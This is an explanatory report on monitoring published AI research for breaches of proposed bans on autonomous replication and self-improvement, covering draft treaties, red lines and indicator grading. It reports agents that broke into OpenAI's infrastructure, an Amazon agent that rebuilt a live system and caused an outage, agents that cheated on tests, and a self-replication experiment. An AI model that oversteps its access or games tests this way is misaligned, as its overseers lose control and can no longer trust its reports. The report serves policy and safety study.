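# Monitoring published AI research for prohibited autonomous capabilities

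## What open-source monitoring of AI research is

Open-source monitoring of AI research means systematically collecting and analyzing information about it that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as papers, code, released models, company reports, filings and job advertisements. Here it would be used for verification, which means gaining justified confidence that another party is keeping agreed rules. If governments banned certain kinds of autonomous AI, or the research that leads to them, outsiders could search this public record for signs of violations.

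No such general international ban is in force as of December 2026, and the monitoring has also only been proposed. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggested reading public AI research as one way to catch those who break the rules openly. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposed a public database of information about AI, similar to one that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, keeps for the nuclear field.

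In open-source monitoring, an open source is any source the public can lawfully use. Intelligence analysts use the term this way, and they call work with such sources open-source intelligence, or OSINT. In software, "open source" describes a licence that lets anyone read, change and pass on the code. A job advertisement from a company that keeps all its code secret is an open source in the intelligence sense. So is a journal article behind a paywall, since anyone may buy it. A public code repository under an open-source licence fits both meanings.

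### The public record

Much AI research still happens in the open. Preprints are papers posted online before peer review, often soon after the work is done, in which researchers describe their own methods and results. Conference papers come later and have passed review, and a monitor can also learn from them who works with whom and at which institution. Code repositories hold the software and a dated history of changes, so a reader can check whether a method works and roughly when work on it began. Model repositories such as Hugging Face offer trained models for download, so anyone with enough hardware can test what those models can do.

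Companies also publish system cards, which are papers released alongside new models to describe their capabilities, their risks and the tests they went through. Krawec dates the practice to 2019 and treats it as a form of voluntary reporting. Some firms now also publish measurements of how much AI speeds up their own research. Company filings list spending, large contracts and the risks that managers must disclose to investors, while patent filings describe inventions a firm wants to protect. Job postings can reveal a firm's plans before any paper exists, for example when it advertises for engineers to build automated researchers.

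Authors and companies choose most of what goes into these documents, so a monitor has to read them critically. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the section on automated research in a risk report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey of model use whose sample and questions made it weak evidence. A reader of public documents can find that a claim is badly argued without learning anything about the company's undisclosed work.

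The AI field is small enough that monitoring its published research may be feasible. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, Scher and colleagues (2025) estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that attendance at the top AI conferences is about 70,000.

### Autonomy, replication and self-improvement

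An autonomous capability is an AI system's ability to carry out long, consequential tasks without human direction. A chatbot shows little of this ability when it answers a question, but an agent, an AI system that uses software tools as well as writing text, shows a good deal when it fixes one fault after another in a broken program until it runs.

Autonomous replication is narrower. It means that an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps running there without human help. For example, a system might move its own files to a rented server, find the money for the rent, and start up again after its owners have switched off the original.

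AI research and development (R&D) automation means that AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. For example, an agent might monitor a new model's training, notice a failure and fix it. Recursive self-improvement is the cycle that could follow, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. One model devises a better training method, its developers use that method to train the next model, and the next model finds an even better one.

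People use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update of November 2026, defines it as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". By that definition it has already begun. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, point out that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives the popular version, in which AI "sort of builds itself" and capabilities explode. A ban on recursive self-improvement would therefore cover ordinary coding assistants if it used OpenAI's definition, but no disclosed system if it applied only to systems that design their successors unaided.

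### Where AI systems stand in late 2026

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains in detail. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives an agent's chance of success as a function of the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it was about two hours and 17 minutes. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can run alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

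In March 2025, METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. The pace has since increased. By May 2026 the best models had exceeded what the task suite could measure, and METR marked all readings above 16 hours as unreliable. METR updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

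All of this concerns work whose success is easy to check. The models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers. It is harder to apply to questions such as which research direction to pursue.

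Agents already do much of the daily work inside the companies. Several leading labs report that AI writes most of their new code, according to Sarma and colleagues. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

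OpenAI's November update gives agents' success rates on its researchers' own tasks. Between March and October, the share that agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

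The best models can complete METR tasks about a working week long, but they failed more than half of OpenAI's real tasks that were two to four hours long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam emphasizes this gap and argues that forecasts extending the METR trend badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam has a point about current capabilities, and METR itself warns that its tasks are much cleaner than real work. But success on OpenAI's longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so the same data are poor evidence that progress is slow.

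The closest outside look at a lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, chiefly AI that assists human researchers and much less AI that works alone. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". Anthropic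 said it made the cuts because the details could help competitors speed up their own research.

There is less evidence on autonomous replication. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) judged in June that escaping from a developer's computers and acquiring resources took abilities that current systems had "not fully demonstrated", but that the gap was closing fast. A month later, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Breaking into a computer does not mean an agent has copied itself, but the two take some of the same abilities.

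### Three neighbouring kinds of monitoring

Most of the literature on verifying AI agreements is about chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains why. Large-scale AI needs a great deal of computing hardware, which is physical, countable and made by very few firms. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Algorithms and data, by contrast, are easy to copy and hard to see. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) covers ways to detect unauthorised data centres and training runs with satellite images, heat signatures, electricity use, customs records and on-site inspections.

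This approach misses small experiments. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them needed less computing power than eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. Eight H100s are more than most consumers own, but too few for any known method to detect reliably around the world. If researchers publish such an experiment, the paper may be the easiest trace to find. The two kinds of monitoring can also share sources. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that news reports and social media posts could help expose hidden data centres.

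Another approach is to test the models themselves, as METR does for its time horizons. Testers run an agent about a thousand times over a week or two and learn what the finished system can do, but little about how its developers built it. Scher proposes using such tests to notice unexplained jumps in ability, which would suggest that somebody had made prohibited progress. The testers need access to the model, so the method fails against a wholly secret project, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Reading papers requires no access to the model, but the reader has to rely on what the authors report.

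The third related field monitors AI systems already in use for signs that they are slipping out of human control. Bollinger and colleagues cite a case from December 2025, in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug fix, chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient course, and caused a 13-hour outage. They would look for such behaviour in conversations that users post online, network traffic and incident databases. Much of this is also OSINT, so it is easy to confuse with monitoring published research, which checks whether people have done work that the rules forbid rather than how AI systems behave.

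### The proposals so far

Scher's paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with limits on AI research, from whistleblowers to code inspections, and covers the reading of public research in a few sentences under one of them. Scher argues that some people who defied a ban might leave public clues by publishing their findings for ideological reasons or organising events. Open-source monitoring might work against these "non-covert rulebreakers", and Scher thinks the practice can "cleanly adapt" to AI because the IAEA already analyses scientific literature for its nuclear safeguards. "Cleanly" seems optimistic, since nobody has tried this and the paper does not test it. For secret projects, Scher expects more from whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering.

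The database Krawec describes would gather research publications, model announcements, company disclosures, patent filings and similar material, and tag each item by country, company, model and hardware. Krawec rates the idea highly feasible because independent researchers could build the database from public material without the consent of any state or developer, but concedes that its coverage would be "unavoidably incomplete". Its stated purpose is to help people follow trends in AI development and report on safety incidents. Finding breaches of a ban is harder, and requires a ban precise enough for a reader to judge whether a paper breaches it. Scher deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should prohibit.

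## Which autonomous capabilities would be prohibited

The wording of a prohibition determines what a monitor should look for. Lawmakers could prohibit an AI capability itself, such as autonomous replication, or they could prohibit research that leads to it, building a system that has it, or certain uses of such a system.

A rule could forbid the capability itself, for example by banning any AI system that can copy itself unaided. The best public evidence of a violation would then be a test result, such as a system card reporting that a model passed a replication test. Developers might not have intended the model to have this ability and might discover it only after training, which makes such a ban hard to obey. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by what the resulting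 system can do. They limit the amount of computing instead, because nobody can confidently predict a system's capabilities in advance.

If the rule forbids research, a paper's methods matter more than its results. A team that tried to train a model to copy itself would have broken the rule even if the attempt failed. A carelessly worded rule might also forbid safety research that only measures whether existing models can copy themselves.

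A ban on building systems with a prohibited capability would not cover a purely theoretical paper. The reader would look for code, a downloadable model or an experiment showing that someone had built the system, and for evidence of who built it and when. A ban on use might prohibit letting an AI system copy itself onto other people's computers without permission. Research papers would rarely reveal a breach, because researchers normally run such tests on their own machines. An incident report from the owner of the affected computers would be much better evidence.

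### The research ban in the draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for restricting research is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do so safely. Article VIII of the draft restricts research, and Article IX covers checking that countries comply.

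Article VIII applies to research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification, and it lists four kinds. The first is better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing needed. The second is training that would let developers avoid monitored facilities by spreading the work across many places, or that is optimised to evade the agreement's computing limits. The third is advances in manufacturing AI chips, and the fourth is designs for faster or more efficient chips. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, so a hidden data centre would be harder to find.

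None of the four mentions autonomy, replication or the automation of AI research, although the agreement aims partly to halt progress before AI can automate that research. A paper about an agent that works alone for a week would therefore count only if it fell under a broader heading. It probably would if the gain came from a new training method. The draft is inconsistent about gains from better prompts for an existing model. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. But according to the notes on Article VIII, the ban should cover better algorithms for inference, which means running a model after training. Negotiators would have to settle this before anyone could screen papers on agents.

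Research on specific applications is exempt as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The draft encourages such work, including medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. A paper's topic is not enough to show that it is exempt. A new way to train a drug-discovery model could fall under the ban if it also made general-purpose models much cheaper to train.

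A body called the Research Controls division would then classify all restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research in their territory and open it to the division for review. They could not conduct prohibited research and would have to stop everyone in their jurisdiction from doing so. The draft does not specify which of the four kinds would be controlled and which prohibited. Outside readers would need to know this because a paper on controlled research would not in itself reveal a breach. The breach would be a failure to submit the work to monitoring, which readers are unlikely to be able to detect from a paper unless the division published a register of the projects it oversees.

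The draft agreement forbids publishing prohibited research as well as doing it. Parties must not assist, encourage or share such work, which rules out funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The list is long because people can split a project between countries, for example when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. A preprint explaining a prohibited training method would be direct evidence of a violation, even if its authors had never run the method. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. The clause would also shrink the public record, because anyone who understood it would have a strong reason not to publish such work.

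The draft also contains a whitelist of techniques, which would be much easier to check. Training runs that use more than 10<sup>22</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, could use only techniques on the list, and runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal. A run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP takes 16 H100 chips about a week. If a paper reported a run between the two limits with an unlisted technique, a reader could spot the problem without having to judge whether the technique brought superintelligence closer.

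The Research Controls division would answer questions from researchers and governments about where the boundaries lie, and could change them. The United States and China, as the first members of the Executive Council, could each veto a change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the boundaries immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Monitors would need to know which rules applied when the work was done, since a change could make a previously legal experiment illegal.

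Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near the boundary, punishes violations and gives people a secure way to report restricted discoveries they made by accident. Internationally, the draft suggests interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors placed inside high-risk organisations. This list does not include reading published papers, but the draft leaves it open to other methods.

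### Reasons for restricting research, and objections

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their main argument for it is that limits on chips stop working if algorithms keep improving. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. The draft lets people own up to 16 H100s without monitoring, and to hold capabilities at the same level, that limit would have to fall below a single chip within three years. Inspectors would eventually need to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong in any case.

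Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar jump could come during the agreement with little warning. Somebody might also find a route to powerful AI that does not use deep learning and needs far fewer chips, which is why Article VIII also covers other approaches to AI.

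There are precedents for restricting dangerous research. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it, though the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. AI is a harder case, partly because much of the know-how is already spread across private companies.

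One objection to the ban is that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and inspect their work. Scher and colleagues admit the risk but argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. They also propose safeguards such as multilateral control and narrow legal powers. Their argument is less convincing to someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely, since the ban would then have definite drawbacks and an uncertain benefit.

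Another objection is that governments could wait until the danger is clearer. The authors reply that nobody can reliably tell when a dangerous capability will appear. They add that once AI can substantially automate AI research, rules on training will not be enough, and governments will also have to control how people run existing models. When they wrote the draft in 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. The labs' agents now do a good deal of daily research work, so by the authors' reasoning, a treaty that concentrates on training may already be too narrow.

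An OpenAI employee who writes the blog Hyperdimensional objects to a ban on AI-assisted AI research. In a November 2026 post, the employee separates "weak recursion", in which a technology helps people make more and better versions of itself, from "strong recursion", in which it plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Weak recursion predates AI, as when railways carried the materials for more railways and programmers used software to write software. The employee supports laws that keep humans in control of AI development but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion so far. The employee argues that banning weak recursion would give up medical and economic gains and hurt safety, since labs use AI to monitor agents and to study how models work.

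The author has an obvious interest in the matter, but the distinction between weak and strong recursion is useful because a monitor can check whether a paper describes people choosing the goals and deciding what to build next. However, developers could hand over these decisions gradually. Each paper might then describe only slightly less human involvement than the one before, and none would clearly mark the point at which weak recursion became strong.

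### Red-line proposals

A red line is a limit that states or developers agree not to cross. The earliest influential red line on autonomous capabilities came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that includes leading scientists from China and the West. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (Beijing, 2024) states, under "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", that no AI system should copy or improve itself unless a human explicitly approves.

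The best-known campaign is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. They urged governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not reached such an agreement.

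The call does not specify what the red lines should be. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* notes that many of the signatories had already backed a more specific statement that would ban autonomous replication, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks and sandbagging (a model deliberately doing badly on tests). The campaign's website gives examples without endorsing them, and separates red lines on uses of AI from red lines on what AI systems do. One example would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Another would prohibit developing any system that people could not immediately shut down if they lost meaningful control of it.

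Small differences in wording would change what a monitor counts as a violation. Under the IDAIS line, a researcher who tells a model to copy itself in a test has approved the copying, so the paper describes nothing prohibited. The campaign's example, read literally, covers developing a system able to copy itself without permission, so the same successful test could be evidence of a breach. Neither text defines "improve", and an agent that tunes its successor's training settings on a researcher's instructions could be either allowed or prohibited.

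The World Economic Forum (2025) published a list of possible red lines that includes a ban on AI systems autonomously copying themselves, but cautioned that some items may lack the properties a good red line needs. In July 2026, an assembly of Nobel laureates and other experts issued the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026). Its signatories say that nobody should start, and no government should permit, fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to monitor and halt it. A paper describing a self-improving system would therefore not breach this condition if the developers could monitor and halt the system.

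AI company staff have made a looser request. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement later that month, warning that they could be close to automating AI research. Fortune (2026) reports that they asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools that would make pacing development possible, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

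Governments have been equally vague about thresholds. In September, 22 political leaders backed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched. It asks UN members to consider an institution that could verify standards and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the call specifies no thresholds and binds nobody. The United States and China, whose agreement the draft treaty depends on, did not sign the call. In a speech to the UN General Assembly the next day, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

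### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Several now have safety frameworks with such thresholds. The website of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company would "halt further development" of a model with critical cyberattack abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards.

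Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold closer to AI R&D automation, defined as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Hyperdimensional reports that Anthropic told investors, in the amended filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Public documents other than scientific papers can thus show how close a company is to a threshold. But Anthropic wrote this threshold and interprets it, and crossing it would break no law.

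### What is binding in late 2026

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first binding international treaty on AI. It commits the countries that join it to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not single out particular technologies or ban autonomous capabilities.

Most prohibitions in national AI law apply to uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills as of 30 July 2026 in the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. The study excludes the United States and China. It found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Its classification has no separate category for bans on research.

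The 24 capability bans are the most relevant to a monitor, but only about a fifth are binding, compared with about half of the bans on uses. Most of the 24 come from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India. None of the 127 prohibitions includes a capability threshold at which it takes effect. The authors regret that capabilities are neglected, because regulators can test a model for a capability before its release but can act on a use or an outcome only after it happens.

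The rules on loss of control have almost nothing in common. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates say AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive humans. The Australian state of New South Wales asks about real-time kill switches and limits on self-replication in its assessment framework for government agencies. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out when a developer must not proceed. A monitor could not use a finding under one rule as evidence that another had been breached.

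Schwab and colleagues found that 56 percent of the prohibitions do not mention detection. Of those that do, more than half leave the regulated organisation to monitor itself. Absolute bans are less likely than conditional ones to specify how to detect a breach, and 27 of the 39 absolute bans name no method. Public monitoring could fill some of this gap, but only for rules about things that appear in public documents.

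The EU has the strongest binding rules of the jurisdictions in the study. Its AI Act bans some uses, including some kinds of facial-image scraping and biometric surveillance. It also requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to do adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and lets the EU's AI Office impose fines. No other jurisdiction in the study legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

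In the United States, federal policy rests on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities and make sure their systems do not hack into others unintentionally. An internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee are to check that they do. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* adds that the one-page text is not legally enforceable, though its measures could later become law. On 3 December, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form their safety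 teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. The accord forbids no capability or line of research, so a published paper could not show a breach of it as it could under a ban.

Bills before Congress mostly require disclosure. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) describes two that bear on AI R&D automation. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to explain publicly how they review risks before using a model internally, send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from such use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model had, without prompting, "demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research and engineering. This wording describes AI R&D automation unusually directly for legislation, but the bill would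 not ban the capability.

Two other proposals would go further, according to a December article in Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before developers release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. None of these proposals has become law.

Some states have already passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and imposes duties related to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), sponsors of three of these laws called recent cases of agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a warning shot. These laws give monitors more documents to read, but SB 53 does not prohibit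 the research.

### A precise line or the right one

Researchers whom a ban might affect disagree about whether red lines are a good idea. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The 40- to 60-minute interviews covered how AI might automate AI research, what could go wrong and what governments should do.

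Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response if crossed. The sample is small and not random, as the interviewers found ten participants through personal recommendations and professional contacts. They also used an AI model to sort the answers into categories. So the study is better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how many hold each view.

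The most important of these reasons is what Field and colleagues call the specification problem. A forecasting researcher told them that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster. Suppose a treaty banned any model with a METR time horizon above 40 hours. Readers could check published test results for breaches if the tests worked at that length, though METR's current tasks do not. But a developer could stop at 39 hours, or build a system that did badly on METR's tasks but was very good at improving AI. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" would match the risk more closely, but two honest readers could disagree about whether a paper breached it.

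Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds the same tension between accuracy and verifiability in how a treaty that limits AI should end. A fixed end date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether advanced AI has become safe. A council of experts could judge safety more accurately, but governments might not accept its verdict. Finke generally favors accuracy. Making the same choice when screening thousands of papers would take a lot of experts' time, because they would have to judge each hard case.

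Scher and colleagues' draft agreement sets numerical limits on training, which they defend because numbers prevent disputes over the meaning of words. Their research ban nevertheless depends on words such as "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically". They could hardly avoid this, because a tiny experiment can produce an important training method. As a result, the rules are least precise in the part of the agreement for which published papers are most useful.

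Interview participants raised other problems. One researcher at a leading company thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Another participant feared that a line could be set too early and block useful work, or too late to be of any use. A third pointed out that a threshold chosen today might look silly once AI had passed it without harm. A former company researcher was more favorable, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

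Almost all the participants favoured more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. They suggested mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research and more outside knowledge of the models that companies keep for internal use. Fist and colleagues would combine the two approaches by having the government learn more now and work out thresholds at which automated AI R&D becomes dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. A monitor would then have more to read, but until the thresholds existed, the only breach it could find would be a missing or false report.

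## What a published paper can be evidence of

Even under a precise ban, few papers would prove a violation outright. Most would contain only indicators, which are observable signs that make an activity more or less likely to be taking place. The IAEA has graded such signs since the late 1990s, and its grades are a useful starting point for AI.

The agency's safeguards department keeps an internal encyclopedia of the nuclear fuel cycle, the Physical Model. For each process it lists the equipment, materials, by-products, research and training that might reveal it. Each indicator is graded strong, medium, weak or sometimes "less than weak" (Versino, El Gebaly and colleagues, 2013, *Integrating IAEA's Physical Model with JRC's The Big Table document search tool*).

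In *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, Renda, Kim and colleagues grade indicators by whether they are necessary and whether they are sufficient. An indicator is necessary if the activity cannot happen without it, and sufficient if it cannot appear without the activity. A strong indicator is both, a medium one is necessary but not sufficient, and a weak one is neither, although it may have some connection with the activity.

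These definitions have no place for a sign that is sufficient but not necessary. A preprint describing a banned AI experiment might be enough to show that the experiment took place, but it would rank as weak because the experiment could have been done without a preprint. Reed and Feldman (2021), in *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA*, describe strength as specificity, meaning how closely a sign is tied to one step of the process. By that measure the preprint is strong. For published research, it makes sense to use the first definition when a sign is part of the activity itself, and specificity when it is only a trace the activity left.

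Reed and Feldman would also score indicators on importance and relevance. Manufacturers can make uranium centrifuge rotors from either maraging steel or carbon fibre, so neither material is essential. Several processes use uranium hexafluoride, so its presence does not identify any one of them, but an inspector would always want to know about it.

### Grading signs in AI research

AI has no counterpart to the Physical Model, so any grades for AI research rest on argument. They also depend on the rule, because the same paper can be strong evidence of a breach under one proposal and weak evidence under another.

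The clearest sign would be a reported training run above a legal limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would forbid using more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to further train an existing model, a tenth of its limit for new models. A paper that reports a larger run is strong evidence because it describes the forbidden act itself, but the reader still has to rely on the reported figures and needs evidence that the run took place after the rule took effect.

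A successful replication test is strong evidence for only some rules. In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research reported, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, what they believe to be the first experiments in which AI agents broke into another computer and set up a working copy of their own model there. The researchers had prepared the target machines with known weaknesses and no defences. The best of four openly available Qwen models succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse the task, and the worst never succeeded.

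A test in which an AI system copied itself with the researchers' approval would be strong evidence of a breach under the Global Call's example of a red line, which covers building systems able to copy themselves without permission. It would be weak evidence of a breach under the IDAIS red line because of that approval.

Monitors would also have to check which model was copied. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate in the study, at 81 percent, but it was copying the files of a Qwen model, because outsiders do not have Claude's. A monitor who read only the percentage could wrongly conclude that Claude had replicated itself.

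Tests of separate replication skills are a medium indicator of the ability to replicate. A model has to obtain computing power, copy its files, start them running and keep them running, so a model that has some of these skills may still fail at the whole task. The UK AI Security Institute tested the skills separately in 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows that two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently on the other skills. In February, the report concluded that researchers had seen abilities relevant to loss of control only in rudimentary forms in the laboratory. Air and colleagues published their end-to-end test three months later, so monitors would have to revise their grades often.

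Many self-replication tests are safety work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of whether agents copy themselves when an automated process keeps shutting down services in a simulated environment. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, comes with public tasks, code and logs so that others can repeat the tests. The word "self-replication" in a title is therefore weak evidence of a breach under almost any rule.

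A released agent that modifies itself is a medium indicator if the rule forbids systems from improving themselves without human approval. Any system that breaks this rule must be able to change itself, but the released agent's changes may not improve it, and a person may approve each one. Monitors could check both by running the agent, since it is public. The same release would be only a weak indicator for a ban on AI systems that design their successors, because an agent can help train a new model without altering its own code, and many agents that rewrite their own instructions cannot train a model at all.

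A new training method that needs little computing power could fall under the draft agreement's research ban. Important methods often come from small experiments, so a monitor should not dismiss a paper because its experiment was small. But Scher cites industry researchers who report that many ideas work well in small experiments and poorly in large ones. Some of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. This kind of restricted research requires a new method, but a small experiment is not enough to show that the method matters. A new method tested only in a small experiment is therefore a medium indicator. It would become a strong one if the paper also showed the reduction in computing power on a large general-purpose model.

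An unexplained jump in a model's test scores is a weak indicator of prohibited research. Such research can go on without having produced a better model yet, and a jump can come from better prompts or from test questions that leaked into the training data. As with uranium hexafluoride, a monitor would still want to know about a jump whatever its cause. Scher would also treat such a jump only as a reason to investigate.

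A change in an author's topics is even weaker evidence. Researchers change topics when they move jobs, win a grant or lose interest, and in AI they do so very often. A computer vision specialist who starts writing about automated research in 2026 is making the same change as most of the field.

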